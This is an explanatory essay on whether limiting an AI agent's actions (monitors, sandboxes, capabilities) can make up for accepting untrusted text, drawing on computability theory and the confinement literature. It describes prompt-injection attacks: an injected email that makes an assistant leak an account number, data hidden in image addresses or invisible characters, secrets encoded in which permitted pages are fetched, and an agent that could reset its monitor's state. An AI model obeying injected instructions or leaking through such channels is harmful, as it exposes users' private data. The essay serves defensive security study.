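# Sandboxing AI agents that accept unrestricted input: what limits on their operations can and cannot guarantee

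## What an agent reads and what it may do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that read data or act on other systems. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can search a mailbox, run a command or send a message. It does so through tool calls, each of which requests one operation. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison explained that the developer tells the model to write a line in a special format whenever it needs a tool, for instance to search the user's email. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that format, runs the search and pastes the results into the model's next prompt, in the same text as the user's request.

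This opens agents to prompt injection, in which the model follows text in untrusted content as if the user had written it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a small example. Alice asks her assistant to summarise an email. The assistant looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. None of these steps sends data to anyone else. But the assistant also has a tool called Fetch, which retrieves web pages. The email comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to fetch a page on the stranger's site, with the account number in the address. If the model follows the instruction, Fetch requests the page and the stranger reads the number from the request.

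*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, lists the ingredients of such attacks as sensitive data, untrusted content and external communication, together called the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of them defeats the attack on Alice. An assistant that reads no email from strangers never receives the instruction, and an assistant without Fetch cannot send the number out. An input limit narrows what may reach the component that chooses actions, while an effect limit fixes which operations the agent may perform, whatever it has read. Input limits make an email assistant much less useful, since people want one largely to read email from others. Whether effect limits can make up for dropping input limits depends partly on what checking the input could have achieved, a question that one school of computer security answers unusually firmly.

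### Input languages and recognisers

LANGSEC, the home page of language-theoretic security (LangSec), describes an approach that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language. A system's input language is the set of all inputs that it accepts and acts on. A recogniser is the code that accepts inputs in that language and rejects the rest. Every program that takes input contains a recogniser, whether or not its programmers thought of it that way, and they have often scattered it through the code that processes the input.

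Languages differ in how powerful a recogniser they need. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, rank them by the hierarchy that the linguist Noam Chomsky devised for grammars:

| Level | Machine that recognises it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine, with a fixed amount of memory | A network packet of fixed length |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton, which adds a stack and so can follow nested brackets | JSON, a notation in which programs exchange records |
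| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton, whose memory grows with the length of the input | A message whose header gives the length of its body |
| Turing-complete | Turing machine, with unlimited memory | SQL, the database query language, once it allowed recursive queries |

For each of the upper three rows, there is a machine that always halts with a yes or a no. For the bottom row, the recogniser may run forever on an input outside the language. A parser can still tell whether a text is well-formed SQL, but because of the halting problem, no algorithm can work out in general what a Turing-complete input will do when it runs, and so whether it is among the inputs that the designer meant to allow.

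The LangSec claim follows from the view that an exploit is a program. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, describes this program as crafted input that runs on whatever computing power the target's input-handling code offers. The designer should therefore keep the input language as weak as the job allows, and treat any extra expressive power as a privilege granted to the attacker. The slogans on LANGSEC add that software should recognise the whole input before acting on any part of it, and that nobody should design a Turing-complete input language.

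Sassaman and colleagues use SQL injection, in which an attacker types fragments of a database query into a web form, as their standard case. Developers used to filter form input with regular expressions, which cannot recognise even the older, context-free version of SQL. Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining the small subset of SQL that the application needs and generating a parser for it, which they believe stops SQL injection completely. They also require that two components reading the same message interpret it identically, and they cite 1998 research in which a security device and the machine behind it reassembled the same network traffic into different conversations. A guard, a check that judges text before an agent uses it, is in the same position as that device. If the guard and the agent's model interpret an email differently, the guard's approval gives little assurance that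 the email is safe.

The undecidability is mathematically proven, but Sassaman and colleagues posit, based on a catalogue of vulnerabilities, that a system whose inputs resist simple parsing "cannot in practice be made secure". They also concede that a provably correct parser shrinks the part of the system an attacker can reach without making the system unexploitable.

### Free text has no grammar to check

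Alice's assistant accepts any email. The set of all possible texts is formally a regular language, and its recogniser is trivial because it accepts every input. Alice would like to allow only emails that will not cause the model to do something she never asked for. Which emails belong to that set depends on how the model behaves, and nobody has written a grammar for it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can mark a value as data and the engine will never execute it. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model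 to approve the application, that line is as much a part of the prompt as the recruiter's instructions. Blocking known attack phrases helps little, because an attacker can rephrase them in infinitely many ways. Marking untrusted passages can make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that any such measure will ever prevent prompt injection as fully as marking values as data prevents SQL injection.

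A developer can choose not to accept free text. A booking agent that accepts only a date and a number of guests has a regular input language, so the LangSec rules apply to it easily, but an assistant restricted in this way could not summarise a letter. If an agent has a tool for running code and follows instructions in an email, those instructions can include writing and running a program. The agent's input language is then Turing-complete for practical purposes, which designers should avoid under the LangSec rules.

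### Limits on effects

David C concludes that designers should rely more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system does, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists sandboxed execution and least-privilege access among the established controls that companies deploying agents can use. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what an agent can do with files, network connections, processes and credentials. A monitor checks each action as the agent requests it and can refuse it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) distinguishes a monitor from a guard, which examines a program before it runs.

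Dongol's simple monitor for the email example keeps a set *C* of tools that the agent currently holds, initially {Fetch, Inbox}, and allows a request for a tool *t* exactly when *t* is in *C*. Reading the email requires Inbox, so the monitor allows it. The monitor also removes Fetch from *C* whenever the agent reads untrusted content, which leaves *C* = {Inbox}. When the model then follows the stranger's instruction and requests Fetch, the monitor refuses. The email still fools the model, but the account number is not sent out, and Alice gets her summary.

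All of this depends on complete mediation, the condition that every action passes through the monitor. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a web page on the design rules that two computer scientists published in 1975, quotes their requirement that every access to every object be checked for authority. For an agent, Dongol takes this to mean that the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which allows or refuses each request. An agent that runs its own browser outside the monitor does not meet this condition.

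Displaying an answer on the screen can also leak data. Willison describes an injected instruction that makes the assistant include an image in its reply, with private data encoded in the image's address. The user's software sends that data out when it requests the image to display it. This involves no call to a web tool, so removing Fetch would not have prevented the leak. A designer who wants complete mediation has to count the display of images and links among the agent's actions.

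### Tool calls as a language

A monitor that checks only tool names is crude, since tool calls contain more that it could check. The calls an agent writes have a useful grammar, unlike the text it reads. A typical call is a JSON record containing a tool's name and its arguments. For example, a call to a weather tool might include a city and a yes-or-no field for the forecast. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) starts from the fact that tool calls have this structure. It argues that tool use and structured outputs (text the model must produce in a fixed shape so that other software can read it) in current AI systems are by their nature LangSec problems.

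For structured outputs, Von Hippel and Miyazono worry about the parser. Developers write such parsers piecemeal and run them next to the application's main logic, without isolation. An attacker who can steer the model through its input may get it to emit a malformed record that exploits a bug in the parser. Tools are dangerous because attackers have spent decades learning to abuse them, and because they typically run on the same server as the rest of the application. Von Hippel and Miyazono describe attacks in which an injected prompt makes the model write a hostile database query, which the tool executes unchanged. The tool should first have forced the query into a predefined safe sublanguage. This extends the older advice about SQL injection from the system's input to the model's output.

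They want a safety layer around tools that can enforce policies, and they give two examples. A grammar can enforce "the database tool never deletes data" by leaving deletion out of the sublanguage, so that no accepted query can express it. "The weather tool makes no more than 100 queries per second" requires a monitor that counts calls, because each call is harmless on its own.

Where enforcing a policy is too hard, von Hippel and Miyazono suggest sandboxing instead. The database tool could work on a temporary copy of the database, and generated code could run in a cloud function with no network access. An injected deletion would then destroy only the copy. But the copy holds the same secrets as the original, so a query can still leak them if its result can be sent elsewhere, and an agent whose job is to update the records cannot do that job on a copy that is later discarded. The paper is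 a call to other researchers and does not test either remedy. Its evidence is anecdotal, consisting of a survey answered by five founders and traffic figures from one hosting company.

Checking only the grammar of calls would not have protected Alice either, because the injected request to Fetch is a well-formed call with a well-formed address. A rule that lists the permitted sites could block it, if the task allows such a list. Otherwise the system has to take into account that a stranger's text prompted the call, which the call itself does not show.

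### Separating the reader from the tools

Privilege separation splits the agent so that the part that reads untrusted content has no access to the dangerous tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

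The best-known version is the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. It uses a privileged model, which has the tools but reads only the user's request, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. When Alice asks for her summary, the privileged model requests the latest email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only the label and requests a summary of VAR1. The controller then passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the answer as VAR2 and shows it to Alice. The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot fetch anything and does not have the account number unless the controller passes it along.

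Willison allows an answer to return to the privileged model only if the controller can verify it, for example as one category from a fixed list. For a related design, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a regular expression that accepts only a number. Either check is a recogniser for a tiny regular language, as LangSec recommends, placed inside an agent that accepts any email. The two remedies therefore overlap, because the dual-LLM pattern leaves the outer input unrestricted but severely limits the input to the component that chooses actions.

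Willison himself called the proposal "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model also remains as vulnerable to injection as any other. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if its task is to draft a reply, an injection can make it copy sensitive data from its context into the draft and hide it there, for instance in invisible characters.

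### What "compensate" could mean

Someone who says that limiting an agent's actions compensates for unrestricted input may mean that no forbidden action occurs, that no secret leaks, or that the agent still does its job. A defence can achieve one of these and fail at another.

In another of Willison's examples, an email tells the assistant to delete the whole mailbox. If the assistant obeys, it harms Alice by taking a forbidden action, but it leaks no secret. A monitor that refuses deletion commands prevents this. Proofs about leaks do not cover such an attack, and Dongol explicitly excludes attacks that make an agent act without disclosing anything.

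The hidden characters in a drafted reply are the opposite case. Alice asked for a reply and the assistant sent one to the right person, so every action was permitted, but the secret still leaked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same gap in designs that fix the plan of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted, since the attacker can no longer choose the actions but can still influence what goes into them. Noninterference, the classical standard for secrecy, requires that what an observer sees does not depend on the secrets. Dongol considers it too strict for useful agents, because an assistant that tells people when its owner is free for a meeting discloses private data on purpose. "No secret leaks" therefore has to mean that the agent discloses nothing beyond what the task requires, which somebody has to specify.

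Limits on an agent must also leave it able to do its job. A monitor that denies every call passes Dongol's security test, which is why Dongol insists on checking task completion separately. Alice's agent could still write its summary without Fetch, because a summary needs no web page. By contrast, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list a task in which an email assistant must reply to a message with the information the sender wants, based on the user's recent emails. This task requires the whole lethal trifecta, because the assistant must read a stranger's text, search private mail and write back to the stranger. Removing the tool that sends email would be safe but would make the task impossible. Asking Alice to confirm each message keeps the task possible, but she cannot see the hidden characters, and Willison expects that users will soon learn to click "OK" on everything.

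## What can be decided from an input and what can be stopped at an action

Suppose Alice's assistant can also write and run programs, and emails from strangers can influence what it writes. Alice wants none of these programs to delete her mailbox. A monitor can enforce this without mistakes for every possible program, because it only has to refuse the deletion when a program requests it. A guard has to predict from a program's text whether it will delete the mailbox, and no algorithm can do that correctly for every program.

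### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find an algorithm that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program finishes on that input or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. Suppose that one did, called *H*, and that someone used it to write a program *D*. Given the text of any program, *D* runs *H* to predict whether that program finishes when it receives its own text as input. If *H* predicts that it finishes, *D* loops forever, and otherwise *D* stops. When *D* receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what *H* predicts. *H* is wrong about *D* either way, so *H* cannot exist.

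Running the program instead of analysing it gives an answer only if the program finishes. A program still running after a year might stop a minute later or never stop.

Amer and colleagues use the halting problem to show that no guard can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever perform a forbidden action, such as deleting the mailbox.

1. Take any program *p* and any input *x* for which someone wants to know whether *p* finishes.
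2. Write a program *q* that first simulates *p* on *x*, without sending, saving or deleting anything, and then deletes the mailbox.
3. If *p* finishes on *x*, *q* reaches its last line and deletes the mailbox. If *p* runs forever, *q* never gets that far and does nothing.
4. Give *q* to the guard. Its verdict on *q* also settles whether *p* finishes on *x*.

Such a guard cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem. Even if the deletion command is visible at the end of *q*, the guard would still have to determine whether the program ever reaches it.

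If a program is harmful, anyone can confirm this by running it in a simulation until it attempts the deletion. But no procedure, however slow, can certify every safe program without also certifying some harmful ones.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result from one forbidden action to almost any question about what a program computes. If a property depends only on the results that a program returns, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide which programs have it. An agent's program can delete a mailbox without ever returning a result, so Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for traces, the sequences of actions that programs perform. They call a policy behavioural if it treats two programs alike whenever both perform the same actions on every input. Every behavioural policy that forbids some programs and permits others is undecidable.

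The proof reuses the program *q*. Suppose the policy permits a program that does nothing. A new program can simulate *p* on *x* and then behave like a program that the policy forbids. The policy forbids this new program exactly when *p* finishes, so deciding the policy would again solve the halting problem. If the policy forbids doing nothing, the same argument works with a permitted program in the final step.

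Policies about a program's text are not behavioural, and many are easy to decide. A guard can check for a banned phrase in one pass. It can also simulate a program's first 100 steps on a given input to decide whether the program deletes the mailbox within them. A policy with such a step limit is not behavioural either, because two programs can perform the same actions in different numbers of steps.

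### Guards: exact only for decidable policies

Amer and colleagues call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard can be trivially sound by blocking everything. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

When the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong on only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would produce a guard that decides the policy. Every sound guard therefore blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. Using a language model as the guard or letting the guard make random choices doesn't remove this limit. For any randomised guard, there is some output that it gets wrong at least half the time.

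The result is close to an earlier one. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, can enforce exactly the decidable policies. For an undecidable policy, it can still enforce a stricter, decidable one. For example, a checker can ensure that every accepted program eventually finishes by accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps, but it will then reject harmless programs that need 101. A guard for an agent can protect Alice's mailbox in the same way, but it will also refuse some useful programs.

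### Monitors: exact for named actions

A monitor can enforce the policy on *q* without analyzing *p*. If *p* finishes, *q* requests the deletion and the monitor blocks it. If *p* runs forever, *q* never makes the request. Hamlen and colleagues explain that monitors enforce such undecidable policies by waiting until the prohibited event is about to occur.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies can be enforced by a mechanism that watches the steps of a running program and stops it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a policy only if each run can be judged by itself and any violation occurs at a definite step, with no way for later behaviour to make up for it. Computer scientists call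 these policies safety properties, and describe them informally as rules that a "bad thing" never happens.

An exact monitor stops every forbidden sequence of actions before its forbidden step and never interferes with a permitted one. Amer and colleagues state that such a monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for any finite sequence of actions, whether the policy forbids it. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, the algorithm only has to look up the next action in the list. The monitored program can be arbitrarily complex because the monitor never analyses it.

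A policy can also depend on what has already happened. Schneider's standard example forbids sending messages after reading a file, and it needs a machine with only two states. For Alice, the rule could be "no send after reading private data". The monitor begins in the state Clean and moves to the state Private when the agent reads private data:

| Current state | Agent requests ReadPrivate | Agent requests Send | Agent requests anything else |
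|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, move to Private | Allow, stay in Clean | Allow, stay in Clean |
| Private | Allow, stay in Private | Refuse | Allow, stay in Private |

Suppose an agent sends a colleague an agenda, reads Alice's bank statement and saves a note about it on her computer. Its trace is Send, ReadPrivate, SaveNote. The monitor allows Send in the state Clean, moves to Private at ReadPrivate and allows SaveNote there. If another agent performs the same actions in the order ReadPrivate, SaveNote, Send, the monitor moves to Private at the first action, allows the second and refuses the third. It needs to store only whether the agent has read private data, and it makes the same decision whether Alice or a stranger's email told the agent to send the note. Dongol's monitor works in the same way, but it removes Fetch once the agent has read untrusted content.

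This monitor enforces the rule exactly, but the rule forbids more than Alice wants to prevent. If she asks the agent to read her bank statement and then send her sister a birthday greeting, the monitor blocks the greeting. Alice only wants to stop private information from reaching outsiders, and Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce that exactly. Whether a message carries information about the bank statement depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the statement had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. Monitors described as preventing such flows enforce a stricter rule, like the one in the table, so they also stop some harmless runs.

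### What the monitor has to see and control

The table protects Alice only if "Send" covers every way of sending. Schneider warns that some ways may be obvious and others "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the designer has to find them all. The mathematics does not help the designer find them. For Alice's assistant, the ways of sending include email, requests for web pages, and requests for images in a displayed reply.

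The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's state, a requirement Schneider calls isolation. If the agent can write to the file in which the monitor records "Private", it can reset the record to "Clean" and then send anything.

A monitor can observe some events that it cannot prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extends Schneider's theory to distinguish these events from the ones a monitor can control. The clearest example is the passage of time. Schneider considers a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, so the rule is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing.

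Even when a monitor can stop a program, it may detect the violation too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program reports that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. The service should accept the report only if the first program will never use the resource again, and deciding that is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor that waits for the next use will detect the violation, but by then two programs hold the resource. Hamlen and colleagues therefore concluded that the class of policies in the earlier theory was only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. An agent that receives a password poses the same problem if the password also works through channels that the monitor does not control. The monitor can refuse to hand over the password, but once the agent has it,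 the monitor cannot prevent its use through those channels.

Monitors also cannot make anything happen. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but the seller can always stop working. Similarly, a monitor can keep an agent from deleting the mailbox but cannot ensure that Alice gets her summary.

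Sometimes it works better to change what a program sees than to stop it. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a folder containing a file whose existence is secret, and a policy that untrusted programs must behave exactly as they would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this policy, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with what it would have been without the file. But an administrator can rewrite every program so that the secret file is left out whenever the program lists the folder. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so nobody has to work out which programs are which. Rewriting the programs this way limits what reaches them, so it resembles an input limit more than an effect limit.

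### When the harm is in a delivered string

An agent that maintains software may write a backup script that the company's server runs every night. The agent needs to save files to do its job. If the script deletes customer records, the agent did nothing forbidden while it was monitored, and the deletion happens later on a server that the monitor does not cover.

Amer and colleagues show that a monitor is no better than a guard in this situation. They add to the possible actions a symbol "!", which hands the string written so far to a person who reads it or a machine that runs it. Let *B* be a set of forbidden strings, such as all scripts that delete customer records. The policy forbids the agent to deliver any member of *B*. For any string *w*, "write *w*, then !" violates the policy exactly when *w* belongs to *B*, so the monitor must decide whether *w* belongs to *B* before it allows the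 delivery. If *B* is undecidable, no exact monitor exists. Waiting worked for the mailbox because the monitor could still refuse the deletion when the agent attempted it, but here the monitor will not be present when the deletion happens.

The limit disappears if a monitor also covers the place where the script runs, because deleting a record is then again a named action that a monitor can detect and block. Alternatively, the first monitor could block every write to folders from which the server runs scripts. A monitor can enforce this rule exactly because it is also about named actions, but the agent could then not do its job of maintaining the backup script.

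The arguments of a tool call can raise the same difficulty. If a monitor receives only "run this query", it has to assess the query's text before the database executes it. Von Hippel and Miyazono would accept only queries from a safe sublanguage, which makes this assessment decidable. Using a database account without the right to delete records also solves the problem for deletions, because the database rejects each attempted deletion during execution, however the query is written.

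The recipient can also be a person or another agent. Amer and colleagues prove that nobody can decide which messages will lead to harm if the recipient carries out every program encoded in a message, exactly and without limits on time or memory. They stress that people do not act this way and that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that permitted outputs can combine into something forbidden, so judging each string correctly on its own would not be enough either.

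### What input limits restore

A designer who cannot monitor a script where it runs can instead restrict which scripts the server accepts. Suppose every accepted program is certain to finish within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text. By Amer and colleagues' argument, harm is then decidable for these programs, because simulating a program for that many steps shows whether it attempts a forbidden action. The construction with *q* no longer works, because *q* contains a simulation that may never end, so the server would not accept it.

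A list of commands without loops meets the condition if each command finishes within a known time, because the list takes about as many steps as it has lines. Loops are acceptable if the program fixes the number of repetitions beforehand. Amer and colleagues note that prescribing a format achieves nothing if the format can still express every computation. For instance, requiring agents to submit their programs as JSON records would not make harm decidable if the records can describe arbitrary loops. The limit has to reduce what programs can compute, and LangSec sets the same requirement for input languages.

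A question about a program can be decidable and still take too much computation to answer in practice. If a program reads data while it runs, one simulation covers only one version of the data. Hamlen and colleagues explain how to decide in principle whether a program always finishes within 100 steps. It can read at most 100 symbols in that time, so it is enough to try every input of that length. With only two possible symbols, there are 2<sup>100</sup> such inputs, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Practical checkers therefore have to reason about many inputs at once or restrict programs further.

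The designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, in which the agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted, already come close to such a restriction. If the list is short and has no loops, software can check each call before the first one runs. However, the list may contain "save the text that step 2 returns", and if the server later runs that text, the text needs its own check.

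### Does undecidability apply to real agents?

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on trust and authorization in agents, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. It argues that an agent with external memory and repeated tool use is Turing-complete, so predicting whether it will perform a particular sensitive action is "mathematically equivalent to the Halting Problem". It concludes that fixed permissions cannot govern agents and proposes granting each permission at runtime, when a score for the system's current trustworthiness sufficiently exceeds a score for the action's risk.

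Their central proof concerns an agent instructed to ignore all outside input, simulate some machine, and execute the restricted action DELETE_ROOT if and only if the machine halts. A verifier that could always tell whether such an agent is safe would solve the halting problem. This is the construction with *q* again, and it shows that no verifier can be perfect for arbitrary agents, but not that fixed permissions fail. If the agent does not have permission for DELETE_ROOT, the system refuses the request, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. If every action passes through a monitor around the agent, the operator can even prove that no deletion will take place, however the model behaves.

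Shi and colleagues extend the argument to permissions that depend on the current context. They write that a command to list files looks harmless but may prepare for one that erases the disk, and that checking the first command cannot reveal this without predicting the whole run. In this example, the prediction is unnecessary because a monitor can allow the listing and refuse the erasure. Their worry is justified where a later refusal would be impossible or too late, as with the lent resource or the script on the server. They are also right that permission to read email covers both summarising meeting notes and searching for password-reset links. But the weakness there is that the permission is too coarse to separate the two uses, which would be true even if the agent's behaviour were perfectly predictable.

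Shi and colleagues report that in December 2025, a phone with a built-in agent caused services such as WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts. The agent had been trying to buy tickets by tapping the screen faster than any human could. In their reconstruction, fixed permissions allowed this because they checked only whether the agent could tap, not how often. A monitor that counts taps per second could have refused the excess ones. Such a rule is easy to decide and doesn't require scoring the agent's trustworthiness.

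The halting problem also probably does not apply to real agents in the strict sense. A model that stops at a maximum length can produce only finitely many outputs. Amer and colleagues point out that the set of its forbidden outputs is therefore finite and decidable, so an exact guard exists, if only as an enormous table. For texts of just 100 letters, the table would need more than 10<sup>141</sup> rows. A particular system may allow a much shorter method, but if the policy is undecidable for texts of unlimited length, no single algorithm can supply the exact guard for every possible maximum length. Amer and colleagues accept that idealised models with unlimited memory can carry out any computation, but add that this alone does not establish that a model can output the particular programs the proof requires. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations would not faithfully simulate an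 arbitrary machine either.

Giving the agent a tool for running code removes much of this last doubt, since an ordinary interpreter then does the simulating. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to models that write programs, but concede that it does not technically apply to real computers, which have finite memory. They argue that checking what arbitrary programs do remains hard in practice, and cite the long struggle to detect malware designed to evade detection. This claim is weaker than undecidability but more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on a guard.

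Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that holds for outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible scrambling a user describes, and that the guard does not know which scramblings the user can undo. For any forbidden text and any permitted text within the length limit, some scrambling turns the forbidden one into the permitted one. So if the policy forbids every text from which the user could recover something forbidden, the guard must block everything or nothing. Amer and colleagues see no conflict with their own result, because their policies are fixed sets of strings, whereas here what is forbidden depends on what the recipient can decode. The argument is most relevant to text that an agent sends to an attacker, who can choose the scrambling in advance. It is less relevant to a script on a server, because the designer knows which interpreter will read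 it.

These theorems don't establish how often a guard errs in ordinary use, since a guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings that hardly ever occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use and any tolerance above zero, some sound guard blocks permitted outputs less often than the tolerance. It passes the permitted members of a large finite set of common outputs and blocks everything else. But someone has to establish which of the common outputs are permitted, and if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can do this for every such set.

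Attackers look for strings that the guard gets wrong, so their inputs do not follow the ordinary pattern of use. Amer and colleagues write α for the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ for the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ for the smallest loss such an output causes. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the guard errs on average. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. The theorems do not supply these three numbers, which have to come from experiments and records of real attacks.

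## Leaks through permitted operations

An exact monitor can stop Alice's assistant from deleting her mailbox because deletion is a named action that she never wants. Leaks are harder to stop because an agent can disclose a secret using only permitted actions. Suppose Alice lets the assistant fetch pages from one bookshop's 1,024-page website, and the monitor refuses every other address. An attacker who can see the shop's server records emails her instructions for the model, specifying which page to fetch for which secret. The monitor correctly allows every request, and the attacker works out the secret from the pages requested.

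Choosing one of 1,024 pages conveys 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. A 16-digit number has 10<sup>16</sup> possible values, or about 53 bits, so the model can send one in six requests. If the pages are numbered, a simple encoding is to use 1,000 of them to send three decimal digits per request, which also takes six requests. None of the addresses looks suspicious, since each one is for an ordinary page about a book.

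A shorter list of pages slows the leak. With two permitted pages, leaking a 16-digit number takes 54 requests. Limiting the number of requests also helps, because a single request to one of 1,024 pages still leaves about 10<sup>13</sup> candidates for the number. But some secrets are much smaller. One permitted page is enough to leak the answer to a yes-or-no question, because the model can fetch the page for "yes" and do nothing for "no".

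### Confinement

This problem is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data and wants to keep it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson assumed that the computer already blocks all unauthorised access and asked what could still go wrong. The service might do its job badly, which the customer could tell from the wrong results, or it might leak the data, generally without leaving any sign.

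Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Others use operations that hardly anyone would think to forbid. For example, the owner has to receive a bill for the service, and the service can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

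A service can leak information even by reading files. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service can therefore hold a file open to signal 1 or leave it closed to signal 0, and its owner can read the bit by trying to open the file for writing. Two more files, one to signal that a bit is ready and one to signal that the owner has received it, let the service send a series of bits. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, which another program can detect because its own work slows down. Lampson called this last method a covert channel because it was not intended to carry information. He distinguished it from storage channels, such as the files, and legitimate channels, such as the bill.

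Total isolation would stop all of these leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical, because a program that may not call any other program cannot even use the operating system. He proposed a rule called masking, under which the customer determines everything the service puts into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the service could only accept or reject the job. For covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity to make the program's behaviour match what the customer specified. A customer who finds this too wasteful can instead accept a limit on how many bits escape.

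For an agent, Alice corresponds to the customer, the model to the service, and whoever wrote the injected email to the service's owner. Masking would require Alice, or software she trusts, to choose which pages the agent fetches before the email can influence the choice. She would also have to find all the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous way of identifying them exists, even for a moderately complex system.

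### The confused deputy

Permissions can also fail because a program acts on behalf of more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

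Hardy argued that the code for debugging output was correct until the compiler received its new permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because some users might have a legitimate reason to send output to that directory, and somebody would have had to update the check for every new sensitive file. He blamed the problem on the compiler drawing authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, when it had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

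Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise the program to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, and typing the file's name would not let the compiler write to it.

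An agent that obeys an injected email is confused in much the same way. Alice's authority lets it read her account number, while the stranger supplies the address it sends the number to. If the agent could send data only to places for which Alice had given it a capability, the stranger's address would be useless. A programmer can rewrite a compiler to use the right capability for each output, but a language model reads Alice's request and the email as one text, so code outside the model has to choose the capability. Capabilities also don't stop the bookshop leak, because Alice authorised the shop's website and the secret is in the choice of pages.

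### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition of secrecy that does not depend on listing channels. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. Goguen and Meseguer model a computer as a machine that receives a sequence *w* of commands from various users. Let see<sub>u</sub>(*w*) be what user *u* sees after *w*, and let *w*<sub>−G</sub> be the same sequence without the commands from group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every possible sequence *w*,

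see<sub>u</sub>(*w*) = see<sub>u</sub>(*w*<sub>−G</sub>).

Under this definition, a system fails the test if deleting a command from the history would change anything on the other user's screen, even if the system permits that command. For agents, Dongol compares two runs that differ only in the user's secrets and requires the attacker to see the same thing in both. The agent in the bookshop example fails this test because it fetches different pages for different account numbers.

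Noninterference covers only what the system model defines as visible. Goguen and Meseguer noted that users can presumably get information in ways outside the system, but did not try to describe those ways. If the definition of what the attacker sees omits when a page request arrives, an agent can satisfy noninterference and still leak information through timing.

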